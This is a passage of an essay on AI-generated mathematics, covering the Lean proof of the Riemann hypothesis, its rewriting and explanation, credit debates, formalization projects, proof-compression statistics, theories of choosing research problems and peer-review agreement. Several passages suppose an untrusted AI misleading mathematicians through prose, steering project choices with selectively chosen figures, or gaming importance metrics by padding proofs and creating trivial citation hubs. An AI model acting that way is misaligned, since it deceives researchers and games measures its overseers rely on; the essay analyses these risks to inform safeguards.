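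Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, gives a better account of the proof's value. Hundreds of theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof removed that condition from all of them at once. People can use these results without understanding the proof. For example, a well-known method for testing whether a number *n* is prime tries every value up to about 2(ln *n*)², or roughly 106,000 trials for a 100-digit number. The guarantee that this many trials are enough depended on the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and programmers can now rely on it. Faster tests that are reliable in practice already existed, so the gain here is mostly certainty. Results that assume the hypothesis for wider families of functions remain conditional because Alpöge's theorems don't cover those families.

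### Two weeks of digging

Mathematicians immediately began analyzing the proof, with AI doing much of the work. They first found that the code contained little obvious waste. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code, and nearly all the rest built the tools it needed, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. A volunteer project that automatically deleted unused code could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

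The proof therefore needed rewriting, and Luke Sernau rewrote it within five days with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Sernau released two editions in lsernau's *grh-lean*. One has about 300,000 lines, with documentation and a guide for readers, and the other, written to be as short as possible, has about 76,000. Jay estimates that the shorter one corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein's group checked the shorter edition, and six kernels verified that it proves exactly the same five theorems as the original.

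Shortening a proof is an ideal task for an untrusted AI because the statements must stay the same, the kernel must accept the result, and anyone can count the lines. Readability has no such test. The edition meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, so an AI rewarded only for cutting lines would have made the proof less suitable for readers.

Others wrote explanations in prose. Rubinstein, working with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, had a 164-page guide ready on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He covers only the zeta function and tries to use the language of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it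 proves outright. Readers can see how the end of the argument fits together, but must rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

McBurnett lists several more efforts from the same period. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which states which steps it takes on trust. Rubinstein followed his long guide with a 45-page outline of Sernau's shorter proof. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive atlas that links the argument line by line to the Lean code. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to families of number fields (number systems larger than the ordinary fractions), but its result depends on three published theorems that nobody had yet formalized as part of the work. By 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians were crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof,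 as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

In less than two weeks, people went from 17 million lines with almost no commentary to a much shorter proof, a map, and several accounts of its structure. This makes it hard to argue that people can't come to understand a checked proof. A long proof that looks hopeless to an unaided reader may be quite tractable for readers with good AI tools.

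The case is weaker evidence than it first appears because the explainers had more than the code. They had Alpöge's note, which named the strategy and gave a timeline of the main ideas, and Tao pointed out that they could also consult a human author. Even so, the accounts still had large gaps in late November. Axiom's extension shows that a person or an AI could reuse the method, but very few people may understand it. McBurnett also reports that Tao judged AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", since it tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the interesting parts.

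Another difficulty in using this approach with an untrusted AI is that the kernel checks the Lean proof but not any prose about it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found a mismatch between the written proof of OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the accompanying Lean code. Alpöge avoided that problem by publishing no written proof, but the AI-drafted guides reintroduce it. Alice let her AI send people only a yes or a no, whereas mathematicians who ask an AI to explain its proof are inviting it to send them hundreds of pages.

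Mathematicians can limit the risk by tying each step to a line of checked code, as Naskręcki's atlas does, and by asking several different AI systems. A hostile system could still emphasize the wrong ideas and lead mathematicians in an unfruitful direction, even though it could not make the kernel accept a false theorem.

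## Where does the value of mathematical research lie?

The mathematicians who studied Alpöge's proof already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true and wanted to know why. If theorems are most of what mathematics produces, a proof checker can certify most of its value, and people could safely get that value from an AI they don't trust. A checker certifies much less of the value of mathematics if theorems are mainly a means to understanding.

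### Thurston and the field that emptied

The best-known argument that the value of mathematical research lies in understanding comes from William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. Collas (2026) recounts that Thurston, in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, asked "how do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" rather than how they prove theorems. He thought mathematicians succeeded when they helped people think more clearly, and that the number of theorems they proved did not measure progress.

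Thurston had seen correct theorems damage a subject. Early in his career he proved a series of striking results about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and warning students away from it, because they thought he was answering all its good questions. Thurston believed that plenty remained. He had presented his results in a form that few people could absorb, and in his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought. This is his own account of a single case, but it happened decades before AI could prove anything of interest.

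Ordinary proofs usually provide certainty and understanding together. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, describes proof as giving both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why a conclusion is true. Anyone who wrote a proof by hand had to understand most of it, so mathematicians rarely had to say whether they were rewarding certainty or understanding.

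### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Tao thinks mathematicians will now have to say where the value of their research lies. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay developed from his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, he starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it each time it proves inadequate. Pursuing only that goal produces many wrong proofs, so proofs must also be verified. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so it also needs a clear explanation. Even a well-written proof does little for a field until other mathematicians accept it and use its ideas, which they do partly through refereeing and publication.

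Tao calls the last stage canonicalization. Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect the result to neighbouring ones and put it in textbooks. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. AI systems depend on it too, since they learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries tidying up.

Of these five stages, a proof checker covers only verification, although it also makes it safer to hand generation over to a machine. There is no similar test for exposition, which Tao thinks can be too smooth. He learned the methods of the analyst Jean Bourgain by struggling through papers that frustrated him. The awkward passages in a human proof often mark the difficult steps, and if an AI smooths them out, readers may not be able to tell where to slow down.

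While proofs were scarce, mathematicians could more or less keep up with writing them up, refereeing them and working them into the theory. Tao cites the second round of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online. Referees passed at least one answer to seven of the ten, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. He predicts that verified proofs will pile up faster than people can process them. He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for the work that follows. If a result's authors can't give a clear, expert talk about it, he would not publish it, even if a checker has accepted the proof.

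Tao also calls canonicalization the stage AI is least able to optimize, because it requires broad agreement, which forms slowly. He is right about the agreement, but canonicalization also involves finding more general statements and better proofs. That work is technical, and an AI could propose dozens of candidates for people to choose from.

### Who should get the credit?

Universities hire mathematicians largely for their theorems, so changing which work counts would change who gets a job. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), the former mathematician David Bessis argued that theorems were only ever a stand-in for concepts. He is best known for proving a well-known conjecture about symmetry groups, but he thinks his best work was two definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. One of them supplied the key ingredient for that proof. He says that under the profession's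 old "honor code", definitions earned no credit and exposition counted against you.

Bessis says the code worked because people could rarely solve a famous problem without inventing good concepts, so a solution was evidence of those concepts. AI can break this link by solving problems without producing any idea that people can use. He imagined a company spending billions of dollars on a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. The real proof took seven months and was eight times as long. Bessis wants mathematicians to say openly that they value comprehension, and to grade AI on a scale that includes it, even if the grades are subjective.

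In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for students, Pavel Etingof (2026) writes that people who publish an AI's proof must explain its ideas in talks, letters and conversations. His reason, which he credits to Paul Seidel, is that "a problem solved" has always meant that the mathematical community understands the solution, or at least has an accessible path to understanding it. Etingof gives those who publish the proof full credit for the paper, including the parts that AI helped to prove, and full responsibility for its mistakes.

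Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, thinks this division of work concedes too much. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), he objects to the idea that people must look for a "meaningful residue" once AI has taken over proving. He would rather reward mathematicians who build formal libraries and reasoning tools, or who find new uses for AI, such as detecting patterns in mathematical data. He writes that computer science publications count for nothing on applications for mathematics jobs, and that many young people who do this work leave for companies.

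In *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak warns that anyone who hopes AI can't pose problems, write exposition or build theories is "bound to be disappointed". He still wants people involved, as teachers and as curious researchers. He expects AI to find abstractions that let people follow its discoveries, much as undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics.

A student who masters an AI's proof and explains it well would do best under Etingof's rules. Bessis would give more credit to whoever invented the concept behind the proof, and Avigad would also reward the person who built the library it uses. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) rejects the whole arrangement. Weinreich holds that a paper certifies that a mathematician has practised the art and come to understand something, and that explaining a machine's proof is no substitute. This view is coherent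 if mathematics is treated as an art, but people who want to use mathematics in physics or engineering have little reason to adopt it.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Long before AI could write such proofs, mathematicians who formalized recent research by hand were learning more than whether the proofs were correct. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a number theorist who had won the Fields Medal two years earlier, posted a challenge on Buzzard's blog. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding parts of analysis on new foundations, and their treatment of the real numbers depended on a theorem about objects they called liquid vector spaces. Scholze thought this might be his most important theorem. But the proof had more interlocking parts than he could hold in his head at once, and he suspected that nobody else had checked the details, so he asked for a formal proof.

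Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers who wrote a formal proof in Lean. They worked from a blueprint, a plan in ordinary mathematical language that breaks a proof into small statements and records which ones depend on which. This let volunteers prove one statement without understanding the whole argument. They had verified the hardest part by June 2021 and finished the full theorem in July 2022.

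The proof was essentially right, though one gap worried Scholze for a day. The argument assumed that some element always reaches a lower limit, which is not always true. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … get arbitrarily close to 0, but none of them is 0. Small changes repaired the argument. Scholze thought an ordinary reader would probably have missed the problem, and this kind of oversight was why he had asked for help.

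Answering the volunteers' questions also helped Scholze understand his own theorem better. He saw that the key step in the proof turns a badly behaved problem about real numbers into a better behaved one about integers. Commelin found that a simpler construction could replace some complicated theory that the original proof had borrowed from another field. Scholze and Clausen supplied the theorem and the main concepts, Commelin's group worked out how to express them in Lean, and software checked the result. People made these discoveries because they had to take the proof apart themselves.

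### Sphere packing, with an AI finishing the job

The sphere packing problem is to find how much of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions the answer is π⁴/384, or about 25%, which balls achieve when their centres form a pattern called the E₈ lattice. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a visiting student, set out in March 2024 to formalize the proof. They wanted to understand the argument better and build a library that others could use, and unlike Scholze, they had no doubts to settle.

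People chose the definitions. The team's Lean code defines a packing as a set of centres and a positive distance *r*, such that any two centres are at least *r* apart. It then places a ball of radius *r*/2 at each centre. To define density, the team took the share of a large region that the balls cover and let the region grow. That share might never settle to a single value, so they used its upper limit, which always exists.

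People also planned the route. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed how to bound the density of every packing at once. Their method needs a function *f* that is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and whose Fourier transform *f̂* (a description of *f* as a combination of waves) is never negative. No packing can then be denser than *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) times the volume of a ball of radius 1/2. In eight dimensions that volume is π⁴/6144, so a function with a ratio of exactly 16 gives the bound π⁴/384 and proves the theorem. Viazovska had built such a function from integrals of highly symmetrical functions called modular forms.

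Her paper didn't have to specify the exact integration paths, because the choice doesn't affect the answer, but the Lean proof did. The team chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments because Mathlib already had the theorem they needed for rectangles. They also wrote new tools for calculating with complex numbers and added the Eisenstein series E₂, a function they needed, to Mathlib.

By early 2026 they had a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, but some of the hardest steps were missing. Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., then finished the proof in five days, bringing the code to 80,000 lines. One step it supplied involves a path that touches a line where the functions are undefined. Hariharan and colleagues, one of whom works at Math, Inc., stress that Gauss built directly on the human definitions and blueprint.

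The team had mixed feelings. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, recalls that the company had contributed openly in November and then completed the proof in secret. He calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. Gauss repeated the same local patterns instead of looking for reusable lemmas, and it proved special cases of results already in Mathlib, as well as that 4 = 2 + 2. Cutting its code to 60,000 lines was harder than generating the proof. The team was still investigating how closely Gauss had followed the planned argument.

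Patrick Massot, a formalization expert quoted by Bessis, feared that companies would take the prize for being first and leave nobody with a reason to clean up the code. Something similar happened to foliations. Math, Inc. has since promised to help improve the code, and Avigad described the community as cautiously optimistic.

His "close to worthless" is fair for a theorem that everyone already believed, but it wouldn't have been for Scholze's. The division of labour in this project may not last, since Gauss later verified Viazovska's related result in 24 dimensions without further input from the team.

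### How much do AI proofs repeat themselves?

Gauss is an extreme case of a common pattern, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026). Safal Aryal compared about 143,000 proofs in Mathlib with about 26,000 from a library of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released. The OpenAI proofs achieved 31% of the logical compression available to them, compared with 73% for the Mathlib proofs.

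Compression here means avoiding repetition. Suppose a proof needs the same 50-step argument in four places, plus 20 other steps. Written out in full, it has 220 steps. If the author instead proves the repeated argument once, names it and refers to it four times, the proof has only 75 steps, counting one for the naming and one for each reference. Logicians call such a named intermediate claim a cut. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that any proof in standard logic can do without cuts, but removing them can make it enormously longer.

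Aryal's program computes the size of each proof with every cut removed. It then finds identical pieces and calculates how short the proof could be if every piece worth naming had a name. It counts savings in bits, with one bit for each halving in length, so going from 220 steps to 75 saves about 1.55 bits. The realized share is the total saving from claims the authors named themselves, divided by the total saving the program finds.

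| Source of the proofs | Share realized, all proofs | Share realized, proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |
| Gauss's sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

The last column leaves out proofs that call automated tactics, which are commands that make Lean generate part of a proof. These tactics produce repetitive steps that no author could name, and they account for part of the gap. OpenAI's proofs also contain many unnecessary claims. About 40% of the proofs would be shorter if every intermediate claim were removed, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

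The difference is smaller than the percentages make it seem. On average, an OpenAI proof could save 0.115 bits and saves 0.035. Saving the other 0.08 bits would shorten it by only about 5%, compared with less than 1% for Mathlib.

Aryal's result is good evidence that AI provers leave avoidable repetition in their proofs, but it is weak evidence about their insight. A program can find every repetition that the measure counts, so a company could raise its score by adding a clean-up step, without any new ideas. Mathematicians usually praise a lemma for being general enough to apply to many different cases. The measure misses this generality because it counts only identical repeats. It also adds nothing to the score for the 74% of intermediate claims in Mathlib that their authors use just once. These claims don't shorten a proof, but they can make it easier to follow.

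A low score can also be harmless. Mathlib's proof that a matrix associated with the E₈ lattice has determinant 1 takes 561,653 steps because a tactic generated the same pieces repeatedly. About 21,000 steps would do, but nobody would learn much from the shorter version.

### The case for theorems

Mathematicians who say that understanding was always the real goal can seem to be changing the standard just as AI begins to meet the old one. Bessis admits that it sounds like an "all-too-convenient excuse". Thurston, at least, was already making the argument in 1994. But the profession chose to reward theorems, for good reasons.

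The old rules for assigning credit gave some protection against favouritism, because a theorem either has a valid proof or doesn't, whereas anybody can claim a deep insight. Barak adds that solving an open problem was the easiest way to show that one had done something both new and interesting. Credit for concepts or exposition has no comparable test. Journals already rely on judgment to some extent. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) recalls a long discussion with editors and referees about whether to split a paper in two, in which nobody questioned the proofs. If proofs become easy to produce, more careers will depend on judgments of this kind.

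Theorems are also useful to people who don't know why they are true, as the many results that rested on the Riemann hypothesis show. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) argues that the primary mathematical value of a properly verified theorem shouldn't depend on whether people found it with pencil and paper or with AI, but also that a result becomes part of mathematics only through understanding. Even Bessis thinks it could be rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations of plasma containment, and put off understanding the results for a century or two, if that brought fusion power sooner. He wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. So for him the value of an unexplained theorem depends on what people want it for, which seems right.

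AI may also take over the work that these writers want to reward. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. He may well be right, and mathematics would then advance faster. But a proof checker would help little in judging definitions from an AI that people didn't trust. In a passage that Bessis quotes, Scholze describes taking two or three years to settle on the definition of an object he calls a diamond, choosing among many close variants. Lean can check that each variant is well-formed, but mathematicians have to try doing mathematics with the variants to find out which one is right.

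## Why is the choice of a research problem hard to specify?

Scholze could spend two or three years trying variants of his definition, but someone choosing a research problem has to commit before doing most of the work that would show whether the choice was good. Several thinkers have explained why nobody can write an exact test for such choices in advance, while others have found ways to calculate parts of them.

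### Simon's architect

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, lists what people usually expect of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent every move from one state to another.
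4. The solver can represent everything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the solution involves acting on the world, the solver's model of the world is completely accurate.
6. All this takes a practicable amount of computation.

A proof checker provides the test in condition 1. Proving a theorem often violates condition 4, because a prover may need an analogy or a method from outside the original problem. Claude's theta lifts were one such method, and the kernel could still check the resulting proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The search for a proof can therefore be ill-structured, as long as the result can be tested.

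Nobody can write such a test for a good house. The client gives the architect a number of rooms and a budget, which Simon expects the architect to multiply by 1.5 or 2. Questions of style, materials and layout come up as the design proceeds, and each brings new requirements. Some parts of the problem become well structured along the way. For example, the heating must keep the house at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside, and a checker could confirm that a design does this.

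Simon's examples show convincingly that people solve ill-structured problems by carving out structured pieces. He also warns against exaggerating the work of setting problems up, because if that were all the work, only the first of a series of similar problems would be difficult. But he merely asserts that AI will need no fundamentally new concepts to handle ill-structured problems. His claim is also only about finding solutions. Even if he was right, an AI could design an excellent house without anyone being able to prove that the house is excellent.

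### Problems without a final test

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, describe a more difficult kind of problem, which they call "wicked". Their examples include freeways, school curricula and street crime. The first of the ten properties they list is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Someone who traces poverty to poor schooling will describe a different problem from someone who traces it to ill health, and each description already suggests a solution. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. It has no final test either, because the consequences of a plan keep spreading for decades.

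Rittel and Webber anticipate the suggestion that planners should write down an objective and let a computer optimize it. An optimizer needs a set of options, constraints and a measure of performance, and they call constructing these "the wicked part of the problem".

Rittel and Webber described "wicked" problems in public planning, not in research. They count solving an equation or analysing a chemical compound as "tame", since everyone can tell when the job is done. But choosing which equation to study has several of the properties of a wicked problem. Nobody has a complete list of the options, and the value of a result may depend on what other people do with it fifty years later. Other properties don't fit research well. A city can't build a freeway just to see how it works, whereas a mathematician who has wasted a year on one problem can usually try another.

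Rittel and Webber's examples show that people with different values may formulate a problem differently, but not that planning problems are *inherently* wicked. The history they recount suggests otherwise. Earlier professionals paved the streets and piped in clean water when most people agreed on what they wanted, so agreement can apparently tame a problem, at least for a while.

### Shared criteria, different choices

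Scientists in one field agree about their aims much more than the residents of a city do. Even so, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argues in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that shared criteria don't dictate a choice between theories. His criteria for a good theory are accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Each is imprecise, and they can conflict.

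His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency with the physics of the day favoured Ptolemy, because that physics relied on a stationary Earth to explain why stones fall. Simplicity favoured Copernicus if it was measured by the number of circles needed to explain roughly how the planets move, but not if it was measured by the labour of calculating a planet's position.

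Kuhn's historical examples are good evidence that competent scientists can accept the same criteria and still disagree, but weaker evidence that nobody could ever write a better rule. They also concern theories that scientists could already compare with observations. Fruitfulness, the criterion closest to choosing a problem, is a prediction about research that nobody has done yet.

In course notes for the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), the philosopher John Norton objects that Kuhn's account would fit a cult equally well, since cults also have stable values and argue about how to apply them. Norton says Kuhn doesn't explain why scientists' criteria lead to the truth. For example, scientists have a factual reason to care about consistency, because an inconsistent theory can't be true. The criticism is fair, but it helps less with choosing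 research problems, because two problems can both have true answers and it is still hard to say which answer is worth more.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, offered a reason why scientists can't write down the rule they use to choose problems. In his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", since people recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. He thought good researchers similarly sense something hidden in a problem before they can describe it. The example of faces shows that people have skills they can't put into words, but not that scientists' hunches are reliable or that machines can't acquire such skills. Programs have since learned to recognize faces from examples. But such a program contains no readable definition of what makes two photographs show the same person, so a checker could prove only that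 the program gave a certain answer.

Writing the criteria down wouldn't be enough either, if all they did was put the options in order. Suppose researchers rank directions X, Y and Z by three criteria:

- by tractability, X, then Y, then Z
- by importance, Y, then Z, then X
- by neglect (how few others are working on it), Z, then X, then Y

Suppose option X beats Y on two criteria out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A majority vote of the criteria then goes in a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, given a few reasonable conditions, every rule for combining rankings of three or more options either has some such defect or always follows a single criterion. Okasha (2011), in *Theory choice and social choice*, applies this theorem to Kuhn's criteria. According to *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, if Okasha is right, the criteria can't determine the choice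 at all, whereas Kuhn thought they left it only partly open. Okasha also examines Amartya Sen's way out of Arrow's original problem, which is to use richer information than rankings. For research directions, this could mean saying *how much* more important or tractable one is than another.

### Two projects

In decision theory, the value of a research direction is *pV* − *C*, where *p* is its chance of success, *V* is the value of success, and *C* is the value the same effort would have produced elsewhere.

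Suppose a team has time for only one of two projects. Project A has a 20% chance of a result worth 10, so its expected value is 2.0. Project B has a 60% chance of a result worth 3, so its expected value is 1.8. Project A's expected value is higher by 0.2, but if its chance of success is actually below 18%, B is the better choice.

Lean would accept a proof that 0.20 × 10 is greater than 0.60 × 3, and also a proof that 0.17 × 10 is less than 0.60 × 3. Both statements are true, but neither helps the team decide whether A's chance is 20% or 17%. An AI could steer the team toward A by supplying the higher figure with a valid proof.

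In principle the team could estimate the chance of success from the record of similar projects. But they would need roughly 700 such projects to distinguish 20% from 17% with reasonable confidence, and few research projects have that many close precedents. The values are even harder to estimate. If A's result is worth 9 instead of 10, the projects tie, and a record of past successes can't show whether an explanation of some phenomenon is worth three times as much as a useful tool.

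Choosing the wrong option loses little when the two are close in value. If A's true chance of success is 17%, A is worth 1.7 and the other option 1.8, so choosing A loses only 0.1. If A's true chance is 2%, A is worth 0.2 and choosing it loses 1.6. A checker can't detect either error.

### What optimal search can settle

The formula treats the choice as final, though researchers can often try one project and then switch. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins solved a version of this problem exactly. If a team had to pay rent for every month it worked on a project, and could stop at any time, the project's Gittins index would be the highest rent at which starting work was still worthwhile. Gittins proved that a team does best, on average, by always working on the project with the highest index and updating the indices as results come in.

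The theorem needs strong assumptions. The team must work on one project at a time and be able to switch without penalty. Projects must not change while nobody works on them, and progress on one must reveal nothing about the others. Future rewards must lose value at a constant rate, and the team must know the value of every possible result and the probability of reaching it. Research often breaks these assumptions. A rival may solve a problem the team has set aside, and a method invented for one problem may help solve several others.

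In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a related problem, and his solution is easy to work out by hand. Each option costs *c* to try, and the searcher keeps only the best result. An option with a chance *p* of a result worth *V* has the index *V* − *c*/*p*. The searcher should try the option with the highest index first and stop once the best result so far is worth more than every remaining index. If each project costs 1 to try, A's index is 10 − 1/0.2 = 5, and B's is 3 − 1/0.6, or about 1.3. The team should try A first and turn to B only if A fails.

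This order remains best until A's chance falls below about 11.5%, compared with 18% when the team could try only one project. The mathematics helps because the team no longer needs to know whether the chance is 20% or 17%. The team still has to supply rough probabilities, costs and values, and decide that these two projects are the ones worth comparing.

### Measuring a theorem's importance

Mathematicians might be able to calculate the values too, at least for theorems. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, treat mathematics as a network in which each provable statement is linked to the statements that imply it. They suggest measuring a theorem's importance by dividing the total length of its shortest proof by the length of its statement. A theorem that takes 20 symbols to state and at least 20,000 to prove would score 1,000.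 A high score means that quoting the theorem saves a lot of work. They also suggest looking for hubs, which lead to many other important results, and for bottlenecks that connect distant fields.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested measures of this kind against mathematicians' choices. He took theorems from Mathlib that its contributors had marked as the main results of their files, put on lists of notable theorems, or called by a name, and compared each with theorems from the same subfield that nobody had singled out. The table shows the share of pairs in which a measure scored the chosen theorem higher; guessing would get 50%.

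| Measure | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Proof length divided by statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Length of the chain of results beneath the theorem | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All measures available once the theorem is proved | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |

Mathematicians' taste is therefore less mysterious than Polanyi's account suggests. It is also less personal, since a single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to each kind of choice. Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions.

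But most of these measures need a finished proof, which nobody has when choosing a problem. Gangloff also tried to predict which theorems some 20,000 ordinary papers would state in their introductions. His measures were right for 52.9% of pairs when they used only the theorems' statements. They were also poor at telling a real theorem from close variants written by a language model, picking the real one in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Even that small advantage disappeared with unfamiliar kinds of variant. The measures did little better at predicting which new definitions mathematicians would consider important.

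An AI rewarded for a high score could exploit these measures without proving anything false. A theorem giving the trillionth decimal digit of π takes one line to state, but no known proof avoids an enormous calculation. The AI could produce as many such theorems as storage allowed. It could also pad its proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that finding the shortest proof in all of mathematics is uncomputable, so in practice people would have to use the shortest proof they know. By a count of steps, Mathlib's repetitive proof about the E₈ lattice would score about 27 times too high, even though nobody wrote it to inflate a score. To create a hub, the AI could write a thousand trivial theorems that all cite the same result.

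People could resist some of this by searching for shorter proofs themselves and counting citations only from a library the AI didn't write. But a new direction would then start with no citations, however good it was. Barkeshli and colleagues include human evaluation, as well as their formulas, among the tests of an AI's discoveries.

### How far do reviewers agree?

If researchers shared a precise sense of what is worth doing, even one they couldn't put into words, they should usually agree when they judge the same work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice. In 2014 its organizers sent about a tenth of submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

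*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment, run after the conference had grown more than fivefold. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. Counting near misses as agreement reduces the overall disagreement from 23.0% to 16.0%. But the committees agreed no more closely on the papers they liked best. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Co-authors who were asked to rank their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time.

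Reviewers of grant proposals judge research before anyone has done it, which is closer to choosing a problem. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

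Discussion increased agreement among reviewers only within their own panel. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides on the group's experiments, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

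These results probably exaggerate the problem. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that all the proposals had eventually won funding, some only after revision, so reviewers were comparing good proposals with excellent ones. Studies of ordinary competitions find more agreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that usually counts as good. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement on proposals for a European fellowship scheme.

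Experts seem to agree more about which projects are weak than about which are best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones, and greater expertise didn't help. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they counted papers' citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores were related to the citations of rejected papers, but not significantly to those of accepted papers. Human judgment may be good enough to discard hopeless projects but not to choose among promising ones.

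Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers wouldn't remove much of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only 3.1% of it to reviewers' stable habits. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after such a correction, about half the variation in scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer.

A formal measure of importance would remove the disagreement, because every committee would calculate the same number. But Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as correctness. Two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree every time but still choose badly.

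## How good is AI at judging research directions?

If expert reviewers agree so little about which research is most promising, an AI may not need to be very good to match them. To test an AI's judgment, researchers have asked experts to rate its ideas, asked it to predict the results of experiments it hasn't seen, or carried out its ideas and measured the results. All three methods give an answer within months, but the value of a research direction may take decades to appear. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common view among AI researchers that "the only judge is time and impact in the real world".

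### Ideas before and after the work

In the best-known study of expert ratings, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated these ideas and an AI's ideas without knowing which were which. The raters judged the AI's ideas to be more novel but slightly less feasible.

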